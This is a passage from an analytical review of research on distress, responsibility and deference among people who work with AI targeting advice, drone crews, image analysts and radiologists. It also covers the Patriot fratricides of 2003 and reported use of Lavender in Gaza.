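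The AI systems influenced what cadets did in the dilemmas, and cadets said they felt less responsible when working with either system. Their implicit sense of agency was higher in the dilemmas than in the other trials. The responsibility result compares work with and without AI, while the agency result compares dilemmas with other trials, so together they do not show that AI made cadets deny responsibility for acts they still felt were their own. A dilemma may make people deliberate more and therefore feel more strongly that the choice is theirs, or it may simply make them more alert, which could affect their sense of time.

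*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate experiment that added time pressure. Thirty-six cadets and officers had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without an AI recommendation. After seeing the outcome, they rated how responsible they felt on a scale from −100 to 100.

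Participants attacked in 96 percent of trials in which an attack was clearly justified, 2 percent of those in which it was clearly wrong, and 60 percent of the dilemmas. Salatino and colleagues had expected time pressure to make participants rely more on the AI, but the type of trial is the only factor they report as significantly affecting the rate of attacks. That rate might not reveal reliance on the AI if the effects of its advice to attack and its advice to hold back cancelled each other out.

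The average responsibility rating was 75.2 without AI and 69.1 with it. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.002) and accounted for about a quarter of the variation left after other effects (partial η² = 0.25). Time pressure lowered the rating from 73.3 to 70.8 overall (p = 0.01, partial η² = 0.18) and from 73.8 to 70.3 in the dilemmas alone.

These drops are consistent but small. Working with AI lowered the rating by 6 points on a 200-point scale, and participants still placed themselves much closer to "fully responsible" than to "not at all responsible". Cutting the time for a decision by almost three-quarters lowered the rating by less than 3 points. If operators react similarly, time pressure could remove most of their chance to judge a recommendation but barely reduce their sense of responsibility. In the theory of moral injury, this gap between responsibility and control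 is a danger.

Salatino and colleagues describe the lower responsibility ratings as an ethical concern, and *Exploring human-autonomous interactions* (Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino, 2026) lists a shift in responsibility among the risks of autonomous systems, alongside the loss of skills. But feeling less responsible might be a relief to an operator. The six-point drop could make her a little less careful and a little less prone to guilt. The experiment can't determine whether either happened, and 36 people rating simulated strikes are a weak basis for predicting how someone would feel about a real one.

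### Three months with a robot adviser

Most of these participants met their artificial adviser only minutes before it advised them. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American military cadets on a strategy course trained for three months in a simulated command centre with an assistant that gathered intelligence and validated targets. The researchers randomly assigned 41 of them to a humanoid robot and 21 to a human in the same role.

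At the end, the cadets faced a hypothetical war in which they had to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians. Sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians would result in about 6 million deaths, and sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers would result in about 4 million. They could also choose one of three compromises in between. After their first choice, the assistant advised them in writing to minimise total deaths, and they chose again. It then advised them to minimise civilian deaths, and they chose a third time.

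The first piece of advice changed the choices of 20 of the 41 cadets advised by a robot (49 percent) and 10 of the 21 advised by a human (48 percent). On the five-point scale, the median moved from 2 to 3, towards sacrificing more civilians. Of the 30 cadets who changed their choices, 28 changed them again after the second piece of advice, and 16 ended where they had started. About a third of all cadets finished more protective of civilians than they began.

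The groups were so small that the true difference in persuasiveness between robots and humans could be around 25 percentage points in either direction, so the near-identical percentages don't prove that the two are equally persuasive. No group answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds simply because they were asked again. All cadets received the advice in the same order, and the second recommendation was closer to what most of them had originally wanted.

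In a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff found that, as with the cadets, moral advice from AI and from humans had comparable influence on civilians across nine dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. Advice to respect moral rules reliably changed people's choices but, unlike with the cadets, advice to maximise the number of survivors had little effect. The cadets had got to know their adviser over three months and may have been more used to counting casualties, and either could explain why such advice influenced so many of them.

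Several cadets questioned the robot's moral authority, including one who wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Yet the robot's advice changed minds about as often as the human's did. Explanations that amounted to just following the assistant never made up more than 8 percent of the total. Most cadets gave reasons of their own, such as the number of deaths or a soldier's duty to protect civilians. An operator who adopts a machine's reasoning in this way could later feel as guilty as if she had thought of it herself.

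### Why some defer and others resist

Part of the dispute comes from using the same words for different comparisons. Holbrook and colleagues measured how often people deferred to a machine adviser but did not test a human one, so their participants might have deferred just as much to a person. *Black Box Warfare* compared approval of strikes based on machine intelligence with approval of strikes based on human intelligence. A person could defer too often by Holbrook's measure and still show aversion to the machine by the measure in *Black Box Warfare*. Among the studies that compared a machine with a human adviser, only *Black Box Warfare* found a clear preference for the human.

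Task difficulty explains more of the conflict. Suppose a person thinks that their own answer to a yes-or-no question has probability p of being right, that the machine's has probability q, and that their errors are independent. If they disagree, the machine is more likely to be right when q(1 − p) > p(1 − q), which simplifies to q > p, so the person should follow the machine if they believe it is more accurate than they are.

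Participants in Holbrook's online experiment rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Given those beliefs, it was reasonable to defer to the robot. But they overrated the robot, which was right only half of the time, while they were right 65 percent of the time without it. The West Point cadets could check the wings and tail for themselves, so they had less reason to follow a wrong answer. An Australian Army study published in 2026 also fits this pattern, as labelled imagery had no significant effect in simple scenes. People who can already see what is there have little use for a label, although this result doesn't rule out a small effect.

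Horowitz and Kahn note that research on algorithm aversion finds people more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise. A simple model shows how this could produce the Israeli result. Let V be the value of killing a genuine target and C the harm to bystanders. If a reviewer thinks the intelligence is right with probability q, the strike seems worthwhile to her when qV exceeds C, or when q exceeds C/V. Suppose she gives human officers a 90 percent chance of being right and the software 80 percent. When C/V is 0.3, she approves both strikes. When it is 0.85, she approves only the one based on the officers' intelligence, even though she trusts the software as much as before.

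High stakes alone don't prevent deference. Holbrook and colleagues showed their participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike, and most still deferred to the robot. But participants were less likely to reverse their decision when they had identified people as allies than when they had identified them as enemies. They resisted advice to kill more than advice to spare people, which is consistent with the caution of the Israeli personnel.

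Differences between the participants may explain some of the remaining difference in results. According to Kahn and colleagues, the earlier survey by Horowitz and Kahn found a pattern resembling the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners are overconfident. People who know a little about AI may trust it more than those who know a lot. The Israeli personnel may also have heard about controversial uses of AI targeting in Gaza. But nobody has given soldiers and students the same task under the same conditions, so the effect of military service is hard to separate from the effects of age, skill and familiarity with AI.

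People seem to defer to machines more when they have less time, at least in civilian tasks. Salatino and colleagues describe an experiment by Rieger and Manzey in which people had 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray of luggage. Time pressure affected their performance with or without software, and they agreed with many of the software's wrong recommendations. In another experiment, by Tatasciore and Loft, people accepted or rejected automated advice about which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission. They caught fewer errors in the advice when they had 12 seconds to decide than when they had 25.

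People who are averse to a system's advice could also come to defer to it if the system has a good record. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varies. A reviewer might begin a deployment sceptical of every nomination, see several hundred good ones in a row, and stop looking closely. The Israeli experiments could therefore describe her behaviour more accurately in the first week than in the third month.

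### Little evidence on distress

The main results of these studies concern choices, confidence and felt responsibility, not distress. The closest the studies come to measuring distress is a two-item scale called Safety, which contrasts calm with agitation, in a questionnaire that Holbrook and colleagues gave after their task. The researchers treat the scale as a judgement of the robot, although the questionnaire's standard wording asks people about their own emotional state.

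Average scores in the online experiment were above 4 out of 5, so participants seem to have been calm. Scores were slightly lower with the talking humanoid (4.22) than with the machine that only displayed text (4.47). Holbrook and colleagues speculate that the text-only machine seemed safer because it did not show disapproval when people overruled it. If so, a system that argues with a reviewer might make her job a little more unpleasant. But the researchers did not measure how calm participants were beforehand, and they say the task wasn't particularly stressful.

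One cadet in the robot adviser study gave an explanation that is closer to moral injury. The cadet had partly accepted the advice to minimise total deaths, but refused to choose the option that killed only civilians because doing so "would make me a monster". The cadet was judging what kind of person the choice would reveal, which is how people with moral injury often think about what they have done. But the cadet could choose a compromise, and the civilians were imaginary. Ethical rules prevent researchers from making volunteers believe they have killed someone, so distress after a real strike has to be studied in people who have taken part in one.

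## Surveys and health records of drone crews, image analysts and civilian AI supervisors

Drone crews and image analysts provide the best available evidence on distress after real strikes. Like the operators of opaque systems, they watch the war on a screen, work long shifts, and may drive home to their families after helping to kill someone. They may also not know why a person became a target. In a typical American drone strike, troops or intelligence analysts identify the target, senior officers authorise the attack, the pilot fires the missile and the sensor operator guides it, according to *Remote Warfare with Intimate Consequences* (Norrholm, Maples-Keller and colleagues, 2023). But people, rather than an opaque system, made the earlier judgements, and they could in principle explain them.

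Unlike drone crews, civilians who check the output of AI systems do not take part in killing, but they may not understand how the systems produced that output. A radiologist, for example, may be unable to tell why software marked a shadow on a lung. The evidence on the strain of killing therefore comes from different people than the evidence on the strain of supervising AI, and nobody knows how the two kinds of strain combine.

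A 2017 systematic review of two decades of research on military drone operators and intelligence analysts found 15 studies, all of US Air Force personnel. Few of the personnel had a mental health diagnosis such as PTSD, but they reported more distress than comparison groups, and fatigue was a significant concern. Researchers have since studied drone operators in the US Army, and an Israeli study appeared in late 2016, but the gap between the low rate of diagnoses and the higher level of distress remains.

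### Diagnoses in medical records

Otto and Webber (2013), in the Armed Forces Health Surveillance Center's *Medical Surveillance Monthly Report*, compared 709 Air Force drone pilots with 5,256 pilots of manned aircraft who had deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan. They searched medical records from October 2003 to December 2011 for new diagnoses, such as depression, and for counselling about problems such as a troubled relationship. They found at least one of these in 8.2 percent of the drone pilots (58 people) and 6.0 percent of the other pilots. Only three drone pilots had a new diagnosis of PTSD.

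The drone pilots had 25.0 new diagnoses or counselling problems for every 1,000 years of service observed, compared with 15.9 for the other pilots. But more of the drone pilots had a history of such problems before the study began (27 percent against 16 percent), and more had deployed at least three times. After adjusting for these differences and for age and time in service, Otto and Webber estimated the drone pilots' rate at 1.1 times that of the other pilots (95 percent confidence interval 0.9 to 1.5), so the true rates could be equal, or the drone pilots' could be 50 percent higher. With only three cases, the interval for PTSD alone ran from 0.2 to 2.2, which is too wide to tell whether flying drones carries more or less risk of PTSD than flying manned aircraft.

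Most of the drone pilots had earlier deployed as pilots of manned aircraft, and only 82 had never deployed. The study therefore provides little evidence about people who had experienced war only on a screen.

Pilots have good reasons to avoid a mental health diagnosis. The Air Force immediately grounds a pilot who receives one, and the pilot typically has to spend six months to a year without symptoms or medication before applying to fly again. A diagnosis also reduces the pilot's flight pay and chances of promotion. Counselling doesn't have these consequences, so a doctor and a pilot might both prefer the record to show a marital problem instead of a depressive disorder.

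A later analysis of Air Force records up to June 2019 separated 2,687 drone pilots from 6,793 sensor operators and mission intelligence coordinators. After adjustment, the pilots' rate of mental and behavioural health problems was less than half that of airmen in other jobs. The sensor operators and coordinators had about the same overall rate as airmen in other jobs, but a 32 percent higher rate of PTSD. Relying on pilots alone could mislead, because air forces screen them especially strictly and a target reviewer's work probably has more in common with that of a sensor operator or intelligence coordinator.

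Sleep disorders were 32 percent more common among drone pilots than among other airmen, and 10 percent more common among the rest of the drone crew. Pilots may find it easier to tell a doctor that they can't sleep than that they are depressed. The rate of sleep disorder diagnoses among drone pilots doubled in 2015, the year Air Force leaders developed a plan to improve morale among drone crews. The plan may have encouraged people to seek help, but the rate rose even more among pilots of manned aircraft, whom it was not meant to help, so something else probably contributed.

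The largest study outside the Air Force, *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022), is more reassuring. It followed 678,548 enlisted soldiers from 2012 to 2014, including 2,856 drone operators. Doctors diagnosed PTSD in 3.26 percent of the operators and 6.87 percent of the other soldiers. After adjustment for age, time since the last combat deployment and other factors, the operators' risk of a diagnosis was 34 percent lower.

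The operators were also 35 percent less likely to undergo screening for PTSD, either because fewer had symptoms or because more of them kept quiet. Among soldiers who completed the screening questionnaire, operators scored about the same as the others. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that operators might play down symptoms to keep their jobs, that the Army may select resilient people for the role, and that resilient soldiers may choose it. They also adjusted the risk of diagnosis for screening scores. If drone work raised those scores, this adjustment would hide part of the harm, although operators' unadjusted rate of diagnosis was also lower.

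The comparison group included every other enlisted job in the Army, some much more dangerous than flying a drone, so a lower rate than that group's doesn't show that the work is harmless. The study also observed soldiers for only about two and a half years on average, so it would have missed distress that emerged later. *Diagnoses of Mental Health Disorders Among U.S. Active Component Service Members, 2021–2025* shows a similar pattern across the whole US military. Pilots and air crew have the lowest rates of mental health disorders of any occupational group, but the figures do not separate drone crews from the rest.

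### A misattributed figure

Nelson's paper reports 93 cases of PTSD among 2,856 operators, or 3.26 percent. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026) says the study found an incidence of 8.2 percent within 24 months, but that figure does not appear in Nelson's paper.

The number probably comes from Otto and Webber, whose 8.2 percent covers any diagnosis or counselling. Norrholm and colleagues, citing a 2021 article by Saini and others, write that 8.2 percent of drone operators received a mental health diagnosis within their first two years in the job. If this is the same number, their description doesn't match the original data. Of the 58 pilots who made up the 8.2 percent, 37 had a diagnosis, or 5.2 percent of all the pilots studied, and 21 had only counselling. The records also covered an average of nearly five years per pilot, not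 two. The 2026 review then reports the mental health diagnosis as PTSD.

The mistake makes PTSD look two and a half times as common as Nelson and colleagues found, and about 19 times as common as in Otto and Webber's records. Xue and colleagues also cite Nelson's study for the claim that crews who carry out strikes have more burnout than crews who only do surveillance. Nelson and colleagues did not measure burnout or divide operators by type of mission.

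### Symptoms in questionnaires

Anonymous surveys avoid some of the pressure to hide distress. For *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms in United States Air Force drone operators*, Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2014) surveyed 1,084 pilots, sensor operators and mission intelligence coordinators who worked on the armed Predator and Reaper drones. Participants rated how much each of 17 symptoms had bothered them in the past month. They met the criteria for PTSD if they reported at least one symptom of intrusion (such as disturbing memories), three of avoidance and two of arousal, all at a moderate level or worse. Forty-seven people, or 4.3 percent, met the criteria.

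Milder problems were much more common. Among operators who did not meet the criteria, 32 percent had at least moderate trouble sleeping, 14 percent were irritable or had angry outbursts, and 14 percent felt distant from other people. Chappelle and colleagues point out that rotating shifts might cause the poor sleep and long hours might explain why people lost touch with friends. A trauma questionnaire can therefore pick up the effects of a bad work schedule.

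About half of the invited crews took part. People in distress may have been more likely to respond, because they wanted someone to know, or less likely, because they doubted that the survey was anonymous. A quarter of participants had deployed to combat before working on drones, so some of their symptoms may date from then.

Emotional exhaustion, one part of burnout, is more common than PTSD in these surveys. Otto and Webber cite a survey of 600 Predator and Reaper crew members in which 19.5 percent reported high emotional exhaustion and 15.3 percent felt very or extremely stressed. Chappelle and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 296 operators, in which 14 to 26 percent had high exhaustion and 7 to 17 percent had high cynicism, which includes doubting that one's work matters.

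The Israeli study is much smaller. Gal, Shelef and colleagues (2016), in *The contribution of personal and seniority variables to the presence of stress*, gave questionnaires to 41 operators between April and December 2014, a period that included a war in Gaza. None appeared to have clinical PTSD, but nine (22 percent) had mild depression and eleven (27 percent) scored above the cut-off for anxiety.

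Operators with more than three years in the job had higher average depression scores than newer ones (5.69 against 2.58, out of 63), although both averages were in the normal range. They also reported more stress. Gal and colleagues explain that pressure on Israeli operators increases with seniority, and suggest that the symptoms might reflect accumulated burnout rather than recent exposure to combat. The evidence is weak because only eight of the newer operators completed the stress questionnaire. The researchers also compared several groups on several scales, so one or two significant differences could have arisen by chance.

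### Why the rates differ

The same survey answers can produce different PTSD rates depending on how they are scored. Chappelle and colleagues found that 4.3 percent of respondents had the required pattern of symptoms, but only 1.6 percent had a total symptom score of at least 50 out of 85, a common cut-off for a high risk of PTSD. In a 2010 survey of 670 operators, 5 percent had reached that cut-off, so the rate on this measure had fallen by about two-thirds. Comparing the 5 percent with the later 4.3 percent would hide the fall because the two figures use different scoring methods.

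Chappelle and colleagues note that the operators' rate is lower than Americans' projected lifetime risk of PTSD, 8.7 percent, but their questionnaire covered only one month. They also report that about 3.5 percent of American adults have PTSD in any one year, slightly below the operators' rate. Neither comparison is fair, because the questionnaire identifies a pattern of symptoms and does not diagnose PTSD.

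Clinical interviews find fewer cases. In *Prevalence of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operators* (2016), Wood, Chappelle, Haynes and others used structured interviews as well as questionnaires. According to Gal and colleagues, the interviewers found no current cases of PTSD caused by remote warfare, but did find raised levels of distress, depression and anxiety. The distressed operators did not regard remote warfare as a significant cause of their symptoms.

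A survey and medical records could give very different rates of PTSD for the same crews. In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 operators, or 1 percent, have PTSD. A questionnaire identifies 8 of them and wrongly flags 35 of the other 990, so the survey rate is 4.3 percent. If half of the 10 avoid doctors, the rate in the medical records is 0.5 percent.

Rates also depend on who takes part. *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019), another study by Chappelle's group, included only the 715 crew members who had witnessed at least one traumatic event in real time. Nelson and colleagues give its rate as 6.2 percent, compared with 4.3 percent in the 2014 survey. Leaving out people with no traumatic exposure should raise the rate even if the work has not become more harmful.

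| Study | People | Measure | Rate of PTSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otto and Webber | 709 US Air Force drone pilots | New diagnoses, 2003–2011 | 0.4% |
| Nelson and colleagues | 2,856 US Army drone operators | Diagnoses, 2012–2014 | 3.3% |
| Chappelle and colleagues | 1,084 US Air Force crew members | Pattern of symptoms in past month | 4.3% |
| Chappelle and colleagues | The same 1,084 | Symptom score of 50 or more | 1.6% |
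| *Combat and operational risk factors* | 715 crew members who witnessed trauma | Pattern of symptoms | 6.2% |
| Gal and colleagues | 41 Israeli operators | Questionnaires | None found |

Given these differences, reporters can easily find a figure to support either view. Air Force Times quotes Norrholm and colleagues, who wrote in their review that drone crews generally show more psychiatric symptoms than crews of manned aircraft. One of the studies they cite for this, by Otto and Webber, found no significant difference after adjustment. Later in the review, they write that drone pilots seem to be at lower risk of PTSD than their colleagues in manned aircraft.

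None of the rates in the table measures moral injury. Norrholm and colleagues suggest that drone crews may suffer mainly from guilt and shame, without enough other symptoms to be diagnosed with PTSD. In a British study they cite, 30 percent of 40 crew members had some symptoms of PTSD, but none had probable PTSD.

Stigma may also keep people silent. Molenkamp, Weerdesteijn and Smeulers (2024), in *A Playstation Mentality to Killing?*, interviewed 11 scholars, soldiers and others familiar with drone pilots' work in the United States, the Netherlands and Israel. They suggested that pilots develop mental health problems, and that colleagues are more likely to stigmatise those problems because the pilots are far from the battlefield. Eleven interviews can't show how common this is, and the interviewees said it varied between countries and units.

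### Long hours or killing

In the 2014 survey, crew members who worked more than 50 hours a week were 2.4 times as likely to meet the criteria for PTSD as those who worked 30 to 50 hours. Those who had spent more than two years at their station were 2.6 times as likely as newer arrivals. Both estimates are imprecise, with confidence intervals that run from just above 1 to more than 5, and neither was statistically significant in a model that included every factor the researchers recorded.

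The results do not show whether overwork harms crews more than killing does, because the researchers did not ask about particular traumatic events. They treated every hour of watching the battlefield as possible exposure to trauma. Someone who works 60 hours a week is more tired than someone who works 40, and has also had more chances to watch people die.

Crews of unarmed drones provide a better comparison. Otto and Webber cite a survey of 264 people who worked on one such drone, the Global Hawk, which is used for surveillance. Thirty-three percent reported high emotional exhaustion, compared with 19.5 percent of crews on the armed Predator and Reaper drones, and 19.4 percent felt very or extremely stressed, compared with 15.3 percent. Killing can't explain why the unarmed crews were more exhausted, but their schedules, locations or more monotonous work might. They may also still have seen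 violence on their screens.

Other evidence points to working conditions. British drone crews counted shift work among their greatest sources of stress. American crews complained most about having too little time away from work. They worked rotating shifts and long hours, partly because staffing was low while demand for drone missions kept growing. Norrholm and colleagues conclude from about 15 years of research that the worst sources of distress for drone crews are operational, such as shift work and long, tedious missions, rather than combat. They name overextension at work and a feeling that the work lacks meaning as the strongest predictors of distress.

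However, the same review reports that killing predicts symptoms of PTSD. In the 2019 study, crew members were more likely to have these symptoms if they had witnessed the killing of civilian bystanders or felt they shared the blame for it. This indirectly supports the theory that responsibility matters, but the study can't show that blame causes symptoms, because people who are already depressed or traumatised may be quicker to blame themselves.

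The two findings are compatible, since long hours and bad shifts could cause most of the exhaustion while civilian deaths cause much of the PTSD. In surveys of general distress, working conditions will usually appear to matter most, because nearly everyone on a crew works shifts and far fewer have seen a strike kill civilians.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 600 of 1,000 crew members work excessive hours, which adds 5 percentage points to their risk of serious distress. Another 50 have watched civilians die in a strike they took part in, which adds 20 points. Long hours then cause 30 cases and the strikes cause 10, even though the strikes add four times as much risk for each person exposed. To prevent the most cases, an air force would start by reducing hours, but to find the people at greatest risk, it would start with a list of strikes that killed civilians.

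A drone crew may follow one person for weeks before a strike, while a target reviewer with a full queue could approve dozens of targets in a shift. If even a small share of those strikes kill civilians, having a part in civilian deaths would be common among reviewers, though it is unusual for drone crews. Many reviewers might never learn of the deaths, and nobody knows whether that protects them psychologically.

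Some researchers have compared the roles within a drone crew, but the results are hard to interpret. Norrholm and colleagues describe a study of 254 airmen by Wayne Phelps in which those who directly or indirectly killed with a drone's weapons reported the most psychological trauma. They give figures of 73 percent for this group, 11 percent for sensor operators who assisted and 11 percent for intelligence personnel who watched. These add up to 95 percent, so they seem to be shares of the whole sample, not the risk within each role. If most of the airmen had fired weapons, that group would account for most of the trauma even if every role were equally risky.

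### People who only watch

Image analysts do work more like that of target reviewers than pilots do, because they study footage and pass on their judgement without operating the weapon. Norrholm and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Bufford and others that divided drone personnel into a distressed group and a healthy one. The distressed group contained more image analysts and more pilots who carried out strikes, while the healthy group contained more sensor operators. Firing or guiding the weapon therefore can't be the only factor in distress, since sensor operators help to guide missiles and analysts do not.

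One case history in the review describes a woman, referred to as Jane, who worked for six years on drone safety at an Air Force base. She investigated possible errors, including unintended deaths, and often had to watch the same footage repeatedly to work out what had gone wrong. After three years she became irritable and withdrew from other people. Later she had nightmares about being present at the events she had reviewed, and she felt guilty, slept poorly and had a strong startle response. When a therapist told her that she had significant symptoms of PTSD, she objected that she had never been deployed and had "just watched videos." She improved after a few months of treatment.

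Jane never chose a target, approved a strike or fired a weapon, so her guilt can't have come from doing so. Her case shows that repeated viewing can be enough to cause PTSD, but not how often it does. It also casts some doubt on the idea that understanding protects people, because her job was to find out why things had gone wrong, and she had much more time than a reviewer who gets 20 seconds per target.

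### The study ordered by Congress

The US defence act for fiscal 2026 orders the Pentagon to study the mental health of people who operate drones in combat. According to Air Force Times, the study must estimate the prevalence of PTSD, depression, anxiety, burnout and moral injury. It must cover pilots and people who analyse combat imagery or assess targets, and compare them with conventional combat aircrew and with troops deployed in non-combat flying roles.

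The Pentagon must also examine shift work and lost sleep, watching lethal operations remotely, isolation and emotional disengagement, and exposure to civilian casualties or traumatic footage. The study will also assess whether mental health services are adequate and suited to drone personnel. The report is due to the House and Senate armed services committees by December 2026.

If the Pentagon carries out all of this, the study would measure burnout, PTSD and moral injury in the same people, which would show whether long hours and civilian deaths lead to different kinds of harm. It would also provide missing figures on people who assess targets, the group most likely to work with decision-support systems.

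The requirements that Air Force Times lists do not mention automation or AI. The study could therefore find a high rate of moral injury among target analysts without showing whether the rate was higher among those whose targets came from software. The survey would be more useful if it also asked analysts whether software had nominated their targets and whether they could see why. The Pentagon could also link the answers to records of which system each unit used, so analysts would not have to describe classified software in a survey.

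### Radiologists and office workers

Radiologists' work resembles target review in some respects. Software marks a suspicious area on an image, often without a useful explanation, and a doctor decides whether to accept the finding and remains responsible for the result. In *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout* (2024), Liu, Ding and colleagues surveyed 6,726 radiologists at 1,143 Chinese hospitals between May and October 2023. Among those who regularly used AI, 40.9 percent had burnout, compared with 38.6 percent of the others.

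After adjustment for other differences, the odds of burnout were 1.2 times as high among radiologists who used AI as among those who did not. This is a modest difference. If 38.6 percent of radiologists who don't use AI have burnout, the rate among those who do would be about 43 percent. The difference came mainly from emotional exhaustion. Burnout was also more common among radiologists who used AI more often, and the association was stronger for those who had heavy workloads or were less willing to accept AI.

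This pattern could arise because checking a machine adds to the work of people who are already busy. But overstretched hospitals may also be more likely to buy AI, and exhausted doctors may be more likely to use it. Liu and colleagues surveyed each radiologist only once, so they can't tell which came first. They also didn't compare software that explains its findings with software that doesn't. A radiologist who dislikes AI may object to its errors, its effect on her pay or the extra clicks rather than its opacity.

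Boston Consulting Group, which advises companies on adopting AI, asked 1,488 full-time workers in the United States more directly about supervision. Its researchers published the results in *Harvard Business Review* in March 2026 as *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*. Workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight reported about 12 percent more mental fatigue than those with less to oversee. About 14 percent of the workers who used AI said they had experienced "brain fry," the researchers' name for mental fatigue from using or supervising AI beyond one's capacity.

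Workers in the survey who used AI to take over routine tasks had burnout scores about 15 percent lower than others, so the survey does not show that AI raises burnout in general. The researchers treat brain fry, which is acute, as distinct from burnout. For a target reviewer, software that sorts routine imagery might similarly make the job less wearing, while software that sends her a stream of uncertain nominations to check might make it more so.

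These were self-reports from a single survey, run by a firm that sells advice on the problem. People who oversee several AI tools probably also have more demanding jobs, and the jobs themselves could be tiring them. People who already feel exhausted may also rate the same amount of checking as more burdensome. A hospital or company could test whether overseeing AI causes burnout by introducing an AI tool to randomly chosen teams several months before the others, and measuring burnout in all the teams before and after.

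Even proof that supervising AI causes strain in office workers would not establish whether it does so in soldiers. Civilian workers can usually pause, ask a colleague or quit, and most of their mistakes can be corrected. Soldiers have less freedom to do these things, but they have training and comrades that may help them cope.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares people who use a system they cannot follow in combat with people who use one they can. Norrholm and colleagues expect humans to supervise larger numbers of increasingly autonomous drones, and say the effect on the supervisors' mental health is uncertain. Much of the research on drone crews describes the 2000s and 2010s, when crews spent more of their time flying the aircraft and finding targets themselves.

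Researchers would also have trouble finding enough people. Suppose 4 percent of operators whose system they could understand had symptoms of PTSD, compared with 6 percent of those whose system they could not. A study with an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, at the usual 5 percent significance level, would need about 1,860 people in each group. The total would be more than three times the number who took part in the 2014 survey by Chappelle and colleagues. A scale of exhaustion or guilt would be more practical, because it measures differences between people who are far from a diagnosis. About 390 people in each group would be enough to detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation.

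The groups would need similar hours, staffing and exposure to civilian deaths, since any of these could affect distress more than opacity does. Their systems would also need to be equally accurate. Otherwise, operators of the opaque system might be more distressed simply because it made more mistakes.

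## Accounts from weapons and targeting systems in use

Crews and analysts have killed people with the help of automated systems in several wars since 2003. Official inquiries, leaks and interviews describe what some of them could see and how long they had to decide. These sources contain much less about how the operators felt afterwards.

### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. Near the border, an American Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, the crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, apparently coming straight at them. The crew sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should have answered. They got no reply, so they fired in self-defence and killed the Tornado's two airmen.

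In 2004 the British Ministry of Defence published its board of inquiry's findings on an RAF Tornado that a US Patriot battery had shot down in 2003. Patriot's computer identified missiles partly by their flight path, and its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to cover many types from around the world. The Tornado met those criteria as it came in to land. It hadn't answered the friend-or-foe query, probably because its transponder had lost power. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew relied on a radio link through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the airspace.

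The crew had about a minute to decide, longer than most participants had in the experiments on machine advice. The board concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft's path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and this crew had practised recognising generic threats, not false alarms. Their training gave them little reason to use the minute to question the symbol.

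Ten days later, a Patriot battery near Karbala shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, after the system misidentified the plane as a ballistic missile. According to Scharre's *Army of None*, there may have been no separate decision to fire. After the loss of the Tornado, units kept their launchers on standby as a precaution. When the false track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, and because the system was in automatic mode, it fired as soon as they were.

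In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, explained why Patriot was likely to misclassify some friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,500 to one. Dozens of batteries could each track many of those flights, so even a very rare error would probably happen somewhere. The board criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation and recommended giving crews more awareness and control of engagements.

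John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for decades, studied the crews after the war. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argued that the Army had automated the engagement process without working out what people would then do. The crews had to override the system at the right moment, but routine drills had not taught them when to doubt it. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but the Army did not cover this in training. Hawley concluded that a supervised system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

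Neither the published findings nor Hawley's essay reports how the soldiers who fired coped afterwards, and the soldiers' own accounts are missing. They had killed allies, and unlike many target reviewers, they could hardly avoid finding out. They may have suffered moral injury from guilt over the deaths or from anger at superiors who knew about the misclassifications.

### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

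Israel's two best-known targeting systems are the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender, which reportedly rates people on how likely they are to be militants. Shereshevsky notes that both systems have come up mainly in media reports. But Israeli officials have spoken openly about the speed of automated targeting. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, whereas a machine now produced 100 in a day.

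Claims about the people who checked Lavender's output come mostly from an April 2024 report by the journalist Yuval Abraham in *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli and Palestinian outlet. He interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that staff checked a sample of several hundred and found about 10 percent were wrong. By their account, the army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the software had picked someone.

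One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, handling dozens a day, and feeling like nothing more than "a stamp of approval". The main check was that the target was a man.

If "dozens" means 36, those checks would take 12 minutes of the officer's day, and three or four of the 36 people would be wrongly marked. The unit seems to have considered 20 seconds per check enough. The officer's account doesn't describe a deadline like that of a Patriot crew who believed a missile was about to hit them, but superiors shouted at officers to bring them more targets, according to the report. Hiring more reviewers would do little in such a unit, because each would still be expected to hurry.

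*The Guardian*, which received the officers' accounts before publication, quoted one as saying, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." The officer trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and said everyone there had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

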